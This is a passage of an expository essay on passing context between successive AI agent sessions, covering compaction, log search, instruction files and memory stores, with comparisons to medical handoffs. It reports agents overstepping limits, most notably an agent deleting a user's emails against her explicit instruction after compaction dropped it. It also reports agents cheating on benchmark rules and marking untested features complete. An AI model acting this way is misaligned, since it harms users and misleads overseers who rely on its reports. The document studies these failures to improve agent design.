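They would run out of room long before the thirtieth session. With a window of a million tokens, the fifth session can read its four predecessors' logs and still have 200,000 tokens for its own work, but the sixth would fill its window with logs before it started. With a window of 200,000 tokens, even the second session would have no room to work after reading its predecessor's log.

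Making the sessions shorter increases the total reading. If the same 6 million tokens of work were spread over 60 sessions of 100,000 tokens, the total would roughly double, to 177 million tokens. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes to replace one long-running agent with many short sessions that each read everything before them.

The calculation gives a low estimate of the reading required, for two reasons. It counts each log once per session, but an agent that keeps a log in its context window reads it again every turn. It also excludes from each log whatever the session read from earlier logs. If the harness recorded that too, each log would be twice as long as the one before, and the tenth would exceed 100 million tokens.

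Real projects have reached this scale. Amp, a coding agent, can read its earlier conversations, which are called threads. Originally, another model read the whole thread at once and extracted the relevant parts, but threads outgrew this method and the developers had to rewrite the tool. According to Amp's *Read Bigger Threads*, the longest thread has gone through more than 68 compactions and would otherwise be over 21 million tokens long. Even million-token threads, which did fit in a context window, produced bad answers because the model gave too much weight to certain parts of the prompt, such as the end.

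A successor can read the full record only when the record is short. In a short chain, being able to read it all is still an advantage over people, and KC and Budathoki's results suggest that doing so is often worth the tokens. In a long chain, something has to choose which parts of the record the successor sees.

### Searching the log

One solution is to let the successor search a log stored outside its context window. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested a very simple version in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. The harness compacted the context whenever it grew too long, but kept a plain-text log of everything. The model could search the log for a word or pattern and get the matching lines. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with a window of about 33,000 tokens, and trained one copy to use the search tool and another with only the summaries.

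On one benchmark, the model received up to 968,000 tokens of records in pieces and saw the questions only afterwards. When a question asked for an exact value, the model was right 97% of the time with the search tool and 14% with summaries alone. When it had to find or count entries in the log of a computer service, it scored 95% with the search tool and 7% with summaries alone. No summary could have kept every value, and the model couldn't know in advance which ones would matter. Searching added only 19% to the tokens used.

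The advantage nearly disappeared when the questions concerned the general course of events. On questions about recorded agent runs, many of which asked why something happened or how a situation changed, the search tool raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1% and used 2.3 times as many tokens. The summaries had apparently kept most of the information needed to answer those questions.

The search tool's benefit also depended on training. In a third test, the model researched three questions in a single run and had to retain its findings until the end. Before training, it scored 40.9% with the tool and 45.2% without it. After training, it scored 46.9% with the tool and 38.1% without it. Part of the gap after training therefore arose because the summary-only model got worse. A search tool may also do little for a model that has not learned when to use it.

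Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found something similar on more realistic work. Their harness saved space by replacing old tool results with short placeholders. In one version the original text was permanently lost, and in another the agent could retrieve it with a tool. Across 32 comparisons, covering four models, two coding benchmarks and four context window sizes, agents with the tool did better in 15, worse in 14 and equally well in three. They rarely used it, averaging about one call every two tasks with a 32,000-token window and less than one call per hundred tasks with a 128,000-token window. Even in the setting where agents used the tool most, about four times per task, they solved slightly fewer tasks with it than without it.

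The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the answer existed only in the log. A coding agent that has lost a file's contents or a test result can usually reopen the file or rerun the test. But the current files don't show an approach that someone tried and then removed, and the agent won't search for such an attempt unless it suspects there was one. In *Handoff Debt*, the log was part of the prompt, so the successors read about the failed attempts without having to search for them.

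In this respect the agents resemble the interns in the 2006 recordings, most of whom could have asked a question and didn't. The interns may have felt that the patient belonged to another team, whereas the agent more likely has no clue that anything is missing. In Martin's parser example, the summary recorded that tests had run but not that one had failed. *LCM* (2026) describes a system that keeps every original message, but says the system cannot guarantee that the agent will always find the right one.

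Developers have tried to make the search easier. Cursor's *Dynamic context discovery* describes a coding tool that gives the agent a reference to the saved history along with the summary. Amp's *Find Threads* adds a search for old conversations by keyword or by the file they changed, which suits a successor trying to understand a particular piece of code. In *LCM*, only a subordinate task may open the original messages in full, so that they don't fill the main agent's context. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) proposes a fixed reading order for an agent new to a project, starting with short files on the handoff, the current state, past decisions and open tasks, followed by selected parts of the log.

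That order seems sensible, given the experiments. A note is quick to read and gives the successor the general picture, and the log can supply exact details. But the note also needs to show where the log is worth opening. In Martin's example, "One test failed on empty input" would be enough for the successor to find the right place.

### Asking the predecessor

A night-shift doctor can phone a colleague who has gone home, and some tools now offer agents something comparable. wt's *Seance* describes how a program for managing Claude sessions reopens a finished session as a separate branch with its old conversation loaded, leaving the original unchanged. The user can then ask where a file went or why the agent chose a design. The reopened copy can answer questions but can't edit files or run commands. Gas Town, a system for coordinating many coding agents, has a similar command that lets the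 agents question their predecessors themselves.

The harness has to load the old conversation into a context window again, so asking a 200,000-token session a question uses about 200,000 tokens, however short the answer. But the successor only needs room for the answer. In the example of 30 sessions, the last one could question all 29 predecessors using 5.8 million tokens, the same amount as reading their logs, without any single window holding more than one of them. However, it would learn only what it thought to ask about. A session that stopped because its window was full also has little room for a question, and the wt documentation warns that very long sessions may come back with part of their context missing and that old ones may expire.

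Reopening many sessions quickly uses up tokens. *Raising the dead*, by a developer who writes as 0x4d44, describes a plan to interview 666 old sessions about how their work had gone. Token limits cut the number to 120. The interviews were still useful, because the reopened Codex sessions' answers included a request for a better way to read sections of long files, and the developer built one.

Reopening a session is another way of reading its log, in a separate window. The reopened model has the text of the old conversation and bases a new answer on it. If the log doesn't record why the agent made a choice, the answer may be a plausible reason that the model has only now come up with. Another copy of the same model, given the same log, should be able to answer about as well. 0x4d44 therefore goes too far in believing that reopening a session reveals exactly what the agents were thinking, free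 of the fuzziness of human memory.

This also weakens a piece of medical advice. *Whoever Holds the Context Writes the Note*, by the physician dfullington, argues that the predecessor should write the handoff note before the session ends, just as a departing doctor should write the sign-out. In a hospital this is clearly right, because much of what the doctor knows isn't recorded anywhere else. With a stored log, a model can write the note later, when it may be clearer what the successor needs. In one version of the experiment in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), the successor reads the predecessor's record and writes the summary itself.

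Reopening the predecessor could also allow a read-back like the one in I-PASS. The successor would state what it understood and what it planned to do, and the predecessor would check this against the old conversation. That could catch the error KC and Budathoki observed, in which a successor misses a warning because the note left it out. It would not reliably catch the predecessor's own misinterpretations. The successors in *Handoff Debt* had no part in writing their notes and could not ask about them, so the experiment does not show how much a read-back would add.

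## What repeated summaries keep and what they drop

In *Handoff Debt*, each note came directly from one predecessor's run, but in a long chain, most summaries are based partly on earlier summaries. The agent summarizes its context and keeps working, and when the window fills up again, it summarizes the first summary along with the newer work. Anything the first summary left out will be missing from the second unless the agent has come across it again.

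### Five handovers in a row

*An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues, 2007) followed information about 12 simulated patients through five consecutive handovers between doctors. After the last handover, 2.5% of the information remained when the doctors only spoke to each other, 85.5% when they also took notes, and 99% when they used a printed sheet of the patients' details.

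If every handover keeps the same share *r* of what reaches it, the share left after *n* handovers is

**share kept = rⁿ**

The average share kept at each handover can be calculated from the totals after five handovers, and then used to estimate roughly how much a longer chain would keep.

| Method | Kept after five handovers | Kept at each handover | Left after thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 2.5% | 48% | almost nothing |
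| Speech and note-taking | 85.5% | 97% | 39% |
| Printed sheet | 99% | 99.8% | 94% |

The last column assumes that the loss stays constant from one handover to the next, but thirty handovers is a realistic number. A patient who spends ten days on a ward with three shifts a day goes through about thirty, and some agents compact almost as often in a single run. Note-taking looks nearly as good as a printed sheet after five handovers but much worse after thirty.

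The printed sheet probably does so well because nobody has to rewrite it. Compaction is closer to note-taking, since each time the model rewrites what it received.

### Test scores mostly hold up

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how well agents do long jobs on three benchmarks when they compact repeatedly. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model to do well on a given test. Four models attempted a few tasks from each benchmark in the same harness, usually twice per task and setting.

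They first varied the threshold, the number of tokens at which the harness compacts, from 160,000 to 380,000. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 5 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have context windows of about a million tokens, and their scores barely changed with the threshold. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also has a million-token window, but it rarely compacted at any threshold, so its steady scores are weak evidence about the effect of compaction.

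GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, was more sensitive to low thresholds on PaperBench. It scored 38% at the lowest threshold and about 60% from 260,000 tokens upwards, where it matched the other models. Its ProgramBench scores stayed level, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to show whether the threshold had an effect. Salle and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the models, which the experiment can't distinguish. Newer models may write better summaries and reorient themselves faster afterwards, or models with larger windows may have had more training on work that continues after a compaction.

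The researchers also compared five ways of compacting, all at the lowest threshold, and found that none clearly beat the default, in which the working model writes the summary. One alternative deleted old tool results along the way, another saved the full history to a file that the agent could reopen, a third removed the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary, and a fourth had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary.

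Some changes to the harness lowered scores, depending on the model. On PaperBench, GPT-5.4 fell from 59% to 43% when the harness removed its reasoning, and by the same amount when Haiku wrote its summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 38% to 18% with Haiku's summaries. Neither change clearly affected Opus 4.6, though Haiku comes from the same developer, which may have helped with the summaries. Saving the full history made no clear difference to the two newer models. Fan and colleagues found much the same when they let coding agents retrieve old tool results.

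Salle and colleagues point to the design of the benchmarks to explain why so many compactions did so little damage to the newer models. The goal is set at the start and no user changes it, and the agent saves its work to files that it can reopen. This explanation fits the results for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose performance held steady on ProgramBench, where nearly everything the agent needs is in its files.

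### Rules that exist only in the conversation

ProgramBench tasks have three standing rules. The agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation instead of adapting or wrapping the original. The rules appear once, in the user's first message. After a compaction, the agent can see them only if the summary repeats them, and it cannot recover them by reading its own code.

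The summaries often left out some of the three rules, although the prompt for writing them included an instruction to keep user constraints that should persist. On average, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 of the rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. A model checked each summary for the rules, and a researcher who labelled 110 of the summaries blind mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, the model had usually counted a rule as present when the researcher had not, so the true losses are probably a little higher.

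The averages combine models that differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Four out of five GPT-5.3-Codex summaries contained none of the rules. Since the GPT models also compacted more often, the late averages must come largely from their runs. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may therefore reflect which models reached the later compactions, rather than a gradual loss of rules within a run.

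Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real work. They took 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and checked which ones the next summary preserved. Overall, the summaries preserved 81% of the instructions. They dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a button the user wanted, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. The last two groups are small (only 39 process instructions), and the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19% when judged by a second model from another developer. Losses in that second judging were still far heavier among process instructions and scope exclusions than among feature requirements.

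The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. It can continue without the rule against using the internet, though perhaps not correctly. Training could reinforce this tendency. *RECAP* (2026), which concerns training agents to compact, points out that the reward comes from the outcome of the whole task and so guides the summaries only indirectly. If the reward does not penalise broken rules, it does not favour summaries that keep the rules.

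*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) complicates these findings. The researchers generated ten long conversations about software projects and put each through three rounds of compaction, adding new work every time. They then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 1,146 questions about the original conversations. It did best on questions about how the user preferred to work, such as an instruction to change only what the user asked for, and got 62% of them right, compared with 36% for lessons from earlier bugs and 32% for facts about the project.

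Some of that lead comes from guessing, because the model got 32% of the preference questions right without seeing any conversation, compared with fewer than 10% of the others. Preferences still did best after allowing for this. One reason may be that the facts in this test were often exact details, such as a limit of 100 requests per minute, which are harder to retain than a request for a feature. The summaries were also long, about a sixth of the original length, which left more room for instructions. The evidence therefore doesn't show that summaries always drop rules first. The evidence that they do comes from agents that have files to work on and can recover most other things.

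### How the losses add up

The formula for the five handovers predicts a much steeper decline than Salle and colleagues measured. Their first summaries kept 69% of the rules. If every later compaction had kept 69% of what reached it, only 2.6% of the rules would have been left after the tenth, but 36% were left. From the second compaction to the tenth, the average loss was about 7% per step, compared with 31% at the first.

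The same calculation can be applied to Dennis and colleagues' test. The overall score fell from 90.1% with the full conversation to 43.2% after one compaction and 36.8% after three. The model scored 11.8% with no conversation, so the fair measure is how much of the gap above 11.8% remained. A third experiment, in *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), had a different result. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project rules in an 88-turn conversation, such as one requiring the agent to retry seven times instead of the usual three, and compacted the conversation three times.

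| | Kept after the first compaction | Kept later | Prediction if the loss stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, three rules | 69% | 36% after ten | 3% |
| Dennis and colleagues, facts and preferences | 40% | 32% after three | 6% |
| Zahn and Chana, 20 rules | 91% | 46% after three | 75% |

The loss might slow down, as it did in the first two, for several reasons. The simplest is that an average can mix very different cases. If 31% of runs lost every rule at the first compaction and the rest never lost any, the average loss would be 31% after the first compaction and still 31% after the thirtieth. The real models are less extreme, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex differ enough to produce some of this effect. Rules differ too, and those that survive one summary may be the ones models are most likely to keep.

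The first compaction also differs from later ones because the rule is still one sentence in a very long history. If the rule makes it into the summary, it becomes one line in a short text, probably under a heading for instructions, and the next summary can copy it. So a rule that is kept in the first summary has a fair chance of being kept in later ones.

Zahn and Chana found the opposite. The first compaction lost only 9% of the rules, and the second lost about a third of the rest. The first shortened the conversation by a factor of nine and each later one by only about two, so heavier compression doesn't explain the larger second loss. Perhaps the first summary, of a fairly short conversation, had room for nearly all 20 rules, and later ones had to fit more into less space. A developer who tests only one compaction and finds that 91% of the rules survive would badly overestimate how many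 survive three.

The same researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 drug-research facts into a short summary, then asked it about individual facts. It answered 40% of the questions correctly and said it did not have the information for the rest, without inventing any answers. When it lost project rules, it gave no such warning and produced work that broke them. A question about a missing fact shows the model that something is missing, but nobody asks the agent about a project's retry limit before it writes code with the usual value.

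### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her computer (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

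That is one person's account of one incident, and Yue wondered whether another instruction in her files had contributed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, therefore recreated the incident. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, an inbox of 460 emails and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until the user said so. The agent had a tool that could delete emails without separate approval. The harness compacted the context once, at 100,000 tokens. A script then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

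Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped it (37%).

These figures rest on only 20 separate summaries, because the researchers made 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each one five times with slightly different wording. The agent might also have been more likely to delete emails later in the job whether or not it had compacted. The best comparison is therefore with another 100 sessions that started from the same summaries and mailboxes, but in which the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule was evidently a large part of the problem, but the agent sometimes ignored the rule even when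 the user had just repeated it. In one session it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

A summary can also change an instruction. In one session, the summary recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had only asked for suggestions. In a milder example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asked an agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded the next step as sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found. Removing unsupported entries from the summaries made agents more reliable in all four combinations of model and benchmark tested. Outright contradictions seem rare, though. Salle and colleagues found only three among their 269 user instructions.

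### Does losing a rule lead to breaking it?

Salle and colleagues did not find clear evidence that losing a rule during compaction leads agents to break it. They write in their main discussion that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, which would rule out a lost rule as the cause. But their detailed counts show this only for Claude Opus 4.6, where 10 of the 12 runs that broke a rule did so before compacting, usually within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. The count was 1 of 11 for GPT-5.4 and 0 of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

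Most of the GPT runs first broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. This is weak evidence that dropping rules led to violations, because these models dropped most of the rules at nearly every compaction, so almost anything they did came after a dropped rule. The researchers therefore looked at what happened between one compaction and the next, leaving out runs that had already cheated before compacting. The violation rate was 0.6% for rules the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% for rules it had kept. In the real user sessions, agents went against 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Violations were more common for dropped rules and instructions in both comparisons, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

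Each scenario in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave an agent a rule, some routine work, and then a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule with the full history in view. After one compaction, they broke one in 30% of runs. To check the cause, Chen gave one of the models a summary without the rule, and it complied with the forbidden request 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model never complied.

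A missing rule can cause a violation if the agent runs into a situation the rule covers. Every run behind Chen's 30% ended with such a situation, and the summaries had to be very short, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. The low rates on ProgramBench are no better as a general estimate, because an agent already writing its own code may have little reason to go online. The risk depends on how often the rule matters and how much harm a single violation would do, which is serious when the rule is about deleting email.

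### Keeping the rules out of the summary

The obvious remedy is to ask for better summaries, but this has a limited effect. Salle and colleagues' prompt already asked for constraints. Wang and colleagues planted 15 different rules in long conversations and research sessions, and the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. A prompt written specially to preserve rules helped, but it still kept fewer than 40% in ordinary chat conversations. (The researchers had built each of these by joining together about 128 separate chats on similar topics, so they may have been less coherent than a real session.)

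One cause is the length of the summaries, which came to only a few hundred tokens and were hardly longer for a conversation of 100,000 tokens than for one of 10,000. In one of the three kinds of conversation, the best method kept about 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. Compacting early and often would be no better than one large compaction, unless the losses slowed down as they did for Salle and colleagues. If ten short stretches each kept 90% of the rules, only 35% would be left at the end.

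Users can help a little. With that method, calling a rule important raised its chance of being kept from 24% to 38%, and repeating it also helped. Stating it in the last message before compaction instead of the first raised the rate from 36% to 80%, but few users know when a compaction is coming.

Keeping the rules separate from the summary is more reliable. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any standing rule to a list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the planted rules. When another model chose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, the share of correct choices rose from about 54%, slightly above chance, to between 93% and 96%.

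After each compaction, Chen's version copies the exact wording of the rules into the context, adding about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero in all seven models. The agents also completed 99% of a set of similar but permitted requests, so they were not refusing everything.

Coding tools already offer something like this. In Claude Code, Anthropic advises users to put any rule that must survive compaction in the instruction file in the project's main folder, which the harness reloads from disk. Rules that apply only to certain files enter the conversation when the agent opens one of those files, and compaction summarizes them away with the rest of the conversation. Rules typed into the chat are also part of the conversation, so important ones are safest in the main instruction file.

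Separate storage has its own weaknesses. Somebody or something has to recognise each rule, which is difficult if the user only hinted at it. Wang and colleagues' list only adds entries, so a developer would also need a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn. An agent can also read a rule and still break it, as the 13 sessions with deletions show. When a deletion can't be undone, a harness that blocks the delete tool until the user approves is safer than a reminder.

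An instruction file is the agent's equivalent of Bhabra and colleagues' printed sheet, because it stays as its author wrote it however often the model rewrites everything else. The human finding that a fixed written record beats repeated retelling therefore carries over well to agents. But a doctor coming on duty already knows how to work on the ward and needs the sheet for details of the patients, whereas an agent most needs its record for local rules, such as a spending limit of $100, which it can't know unless something passes them on. It can usually recover the details of its work from its files, and training gives it some general norms, such as not destroying a live database. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of such norms by only 6 percentage points, compared with 50 for local rules.

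## Unwritten knowledge and memory between sessions

A printed handoff sheet never holds everything that matters about a patient. A nurse who cared for him two nights ago may notice that he is more confused now. An engineer who has worked on a program for a year remembers which part breaks whenever someone changes it. This is tacit knowledge, which workers have from experience but have not written down. Much of it survives a human handoff because the same people come back the next day and colleagues can ask them questions in the meantime.

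An agent session starts with a lot of general knowledge from training, possibly including more about a programming language than most engineers know. But its only information about the particular task is what people or earlier sessions stored.

### What familiarity is worth

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much such experience helps a person. The study, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is mostly about how long a task agents can complete. In a side experiment, the researchers compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories on real issues from that repository. The contractors, who came from a pool of professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

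Only four issues have times for both groups.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Additional time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min |
| 9-2 (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

The times slightly flatter the contractors, because their solution to issue 8 still needed corrections before the maintainers could use it.

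The difference in minutes may express this gap better than a ratio. The maintainers needed only five minutes for three of the issues, so any time a newcomer spends learning the code makes the ratio enormous. The additional time varied much less, from 64 to 93 minutes. Four issues can't establish a pattern, but this time looks more like a one-time period of getting to know the code than a permanent handicap. That period is probably longer for larger jobs. Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute much.

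Some of what slowed the contractors would not apply to an agent. The contractors often had to find out what a tool or a statistical technique was. The models that attempted the same issues knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. On issue 11, which only required simple comments in ten files, the models did not succeed in about 30 attempts. Those models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so their failures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

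The researchers' account of what maintainers know is less dated. When a bug appears, a maintainer may guess the cause from earlier bugs in the same package, find the right place quickly, and choose between a quick patch and a thorough fix because they know their organisation's priorities. An agent can partly make up for not knowing the code by reading it fast, and it can look up old bugs if somebody recorded them, but the organisation's priorities are often not written down.

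### A series of contractors

On a ward, most handoffs update people who already share the background. A chain of agent sessions is closer to a series of skilled contractors who each know the trade, have never seen the job, and leave for good at the end. If each contractor needs 80 minutes to learn the code, thirty of them spend 40 hours on it, while a single maintainer needs those 80 minutes only once. Agents read far faster than people, so the delay is much shorter for them, but it recurs in every session.

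A log should help agents more than it would help people, because whatever a model learns during a session is in the text of its context window. In principle, a successor that read exactly the same text would know everything its predecessor knew. But some developers hide the model's reasoning and some harnesses delete it, so the log may show what the agent did but not why. And a maintainer's feel for the code comes from hundreds of jobs, whose logs together would not fit in any context window.

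Other knowledge is never written down. Suppose a client rejects three designs without giving a reason. The log records the rejections, but an engineer who was in the room may have a fair idea of what the client would accept.

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested whether a log can stand in for experience of earlier jobs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 99 bug fixes with and without logs from agents that had already solved a related problem in the same repository. Such logs were available for nearly every bug. The model fixed 23 bugs without the logs and 24 with them. With the logs, it took about 50 turns per bug instead of 70, but the logs were so long that the cost rose by about 70%. The model referred to only about a quarter of the file names and other identifiers in them. It also produced more patches that did not fit the code (11 instead of 7), perhaps because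 it relied on the old log instead of exploring for itself.

These logs came from separate, finished jobs, so the result is compatible with *Handoff Debt*, where successors avoided a lot of repeated work when they had the log of the unfinished job they were continuing.

### Progress files and feature lists

Developers have tried to write down more of what a returning worker would remember. The best-known attempt is the progress file and feature list in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025), which borrows from the daily habits of good software engineers. Each new session reads the progress file and the history in Git, a system that records every change to the code with a short message.

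The feature list is mainly meant to keep sessions from declaring the job finished too early. An engineer who returns to a project remembers what the client asked for. A new session may find a website that works and looks complete, with nothing in the code to show that the client wanted a hundred more features. The list defines "finished" so that the session doesn't have to judge by how the website looks. According to AI Engineer, Anthropic's team stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

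Anthropic also found that agents often marked features on the list as complete without testing them as a user would. This can do more damage than a missing note, because later sessions have little reason to return to a feature marked as complete. Some developers don't rely on the agent's claim that work is complete. In the "Ralph Wiggum" method, which Anthropic mentions as a similar approach, hooks or scripts keep the agent working.

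Agents also stop too early when there is no handoff. Kwa and colleagues reviewed a sample of failed single-agent runs and found that o1 had abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of 32. It often submitted an answer before looking at all the code it needed. GPT-4 abandoned the task prematurely in 8 of 31, though o1's failures were on harder tasks. So when a session in a chain declares the task finished too early, the handoff may not be the cause.

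### Instruction files

Many repositories contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read at the start of a session. It is the closest equivalent to the induction notes a company gives a new contractor. The file seems to help surprisingly little with ordinary bug fixes and features.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tests four coding agents on SWE-bench and on a new benchmark of less popular repositories whose developers had written an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. The files always increased the number of steps and the cost, by more than 20% according to *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026). Files written by developers slightly raised the share of tasks solved and files written by a model slightly lowered it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, so they tested more and explored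 more widely. The files did not work well as an overview of the repository.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached much the same conclusion from 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex on 17 real tasks. The choice of what to put in the agent's context made no measurable difference to correctness. The data rule out an effect larger than 10 to 15 percentage points, though a smaller gain could still be useful. Khatri also found that the agents failed mostly because they lacked implementation skills, such as designing a feature or connecting its parts correctly, rather than facts about the repository that a file could have supplied.

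This is hard to reconcile with the METR comparison, in which newcomers were much slower because they didn't know the code. One possible explanation is that agents can find most of what they need within minutes by reading the repository. Another is that a file contains only what the maintainers could put into words, and their speed comes from knowledge they couldn't write down. Khatri's list of failures is compatible with both. For example, agents often chose the wrong pattern for a piece of code, and knowing which pattern suits a project could count as general skill or as local experience.

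Both studies measured whether the code was correct. An agent can write correct code and still break a rule about which files to leave alone, so the results are not evidence against using an instruction file for standing rules.

### Memory stores that agents write

A memory store does more than a progress file, because the agent or its harness adds to it continually and looks up entries when they seem relevant. *LEDGER* (2026) gives examples of what a coding agent would otherwise have to rediscover in every session: which database a service uses, which branch it deploys from, and who is on call.

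Memory helps most when a fact exists nowhere else. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built a test in which, for example, a customer and an agent agree on a partial refund in one conversation and the agent has to pay the right amount in a later one. They checked that the agent could not find the amount any other way. The agent never succeeded on such tasks without memory, but with it succeeded 55% to 100% of the time on the easiest ones, depending on the type of task and the kind of store. Rereading the full record of past conversations also worked, but it was never the most economical method.

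In coding, where the agent can recover many facts from the files, the gains are smaller. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) includes 68 tasks that an agent failed in three attempts without memory. The agent's partial fixes passed 18% of the tests that a full solution should pass. With various memory systems, that rose to 23–29%. Selecting tasks because the agent failed them without memory probably exaggerates the gain, since a fourth attempt without memory might also have gone a little better. The memories rarely led the agent to files it would otherwise have missed, but helped more with what to change inside a file.

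Chen and colleagues had more success with short memories than with full logs. They reduced each old log to about 270 tokens under four headings: where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it, and how it checked the fix. Over three rounds of the 99 tasks, Sonnet 4.5 solved 27.6% with these short memories and some further help when it got stuck, compared with 24.9% without memory. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22). The cost fell by 17%.

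The same documents seemed to hurt stronger models. Three models that solved fewer than a third of the tasks unaided gained between 1 and 4 points. The two strongest did worse with every version of the memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The researchers suspect that a description of an old bug distracts a model that would have found the new one by itself. They ran each comparison across models only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the pattern holds, notes about how to do the work will become less valuable as models improve, but notes about facts a model cannot work out, such as an agreed refund, will remain as valuable as before.

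Experience can also make an agent careless, as it can people who know a job well. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that agents with retained experience repeated less exploration but sometimes skipped checks that the current task needed.

### When the facts change

A memory that was right when the agent wrote it can become wrong. Most of the facts in *LEDGER*'s examples eventually change. A returning engineer usually hears that the team has moved to a new database, while a memory store keeps the old entry until something replaces it.

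*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that outdated memory can be worse than none. Each task required a choice of tool, and the memory recorded which tool had worked before. Partway through, the researchers reversed which tool was right. An append-only memory did well before the reversal, but afterwards it led to the right choice 21% of the time, compared with 31% for no memory at all. A memory that withdrew entries once new evidence contradicted them reached 95%. Replacing the old entry with the latest success did no better than the append-only memory, because the old entry kept leading to the wrong tool and there was no new success to replace it.

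The logic is simple. Memory does more harm than good when

**chance of retrieving an outdated fact × chance of following it > benefit from the facts that are still true**

If an agent retrieved an outdated fact in 30% of its tasks and followed it half the time, memory would cause 15% of its tasks to fail. Memory would be worthwhile only if the facts that are still true prevented failure in more than 15% of tasks.

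Zhou and colleagues' test used a fixed program to make the choices, whereas a language model might have disregarded an old entry. The test therefore shows how the damage arises, but not how often it happens to real agents. *When Memory Lies* (2026) reports a similar result with a real model, GPT-4o, which had to find its way through an environment with deadly squares using stored memories of the layout. With outdated memories, it succeeded 14% of the time and died 74% of the time, compared with 29% and 28% without memories. Removing the outdated entries recovered much of the lost performance, although in the most successful version the researchers supplied correct labels showing which entries to remove.

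An agent may retrieve a correct entry and still fail to act on it. In some of Mishra and Mishra's tasks, a user changed a fact before the agent needed it. The agent succeeded on only 35% to 70% of these tasks when it searched a store that kept every version, compared with 75% to 100% with a store that overwrote old values. The search returned the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true number is probably a little higher, because the automatic check missed some cases where the agent had written the value in another form. The old value often appeared next to the new one with no sign of which was more recent.

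However, append-only memory did better than overwriting in *AMBER* (2026), which compares the two approaches in agents that use websites. After a site rejected an action, agents that rewrote their memory at every step still had the error message three steps later in only 7.5% of runs. They repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that only added to their memory.

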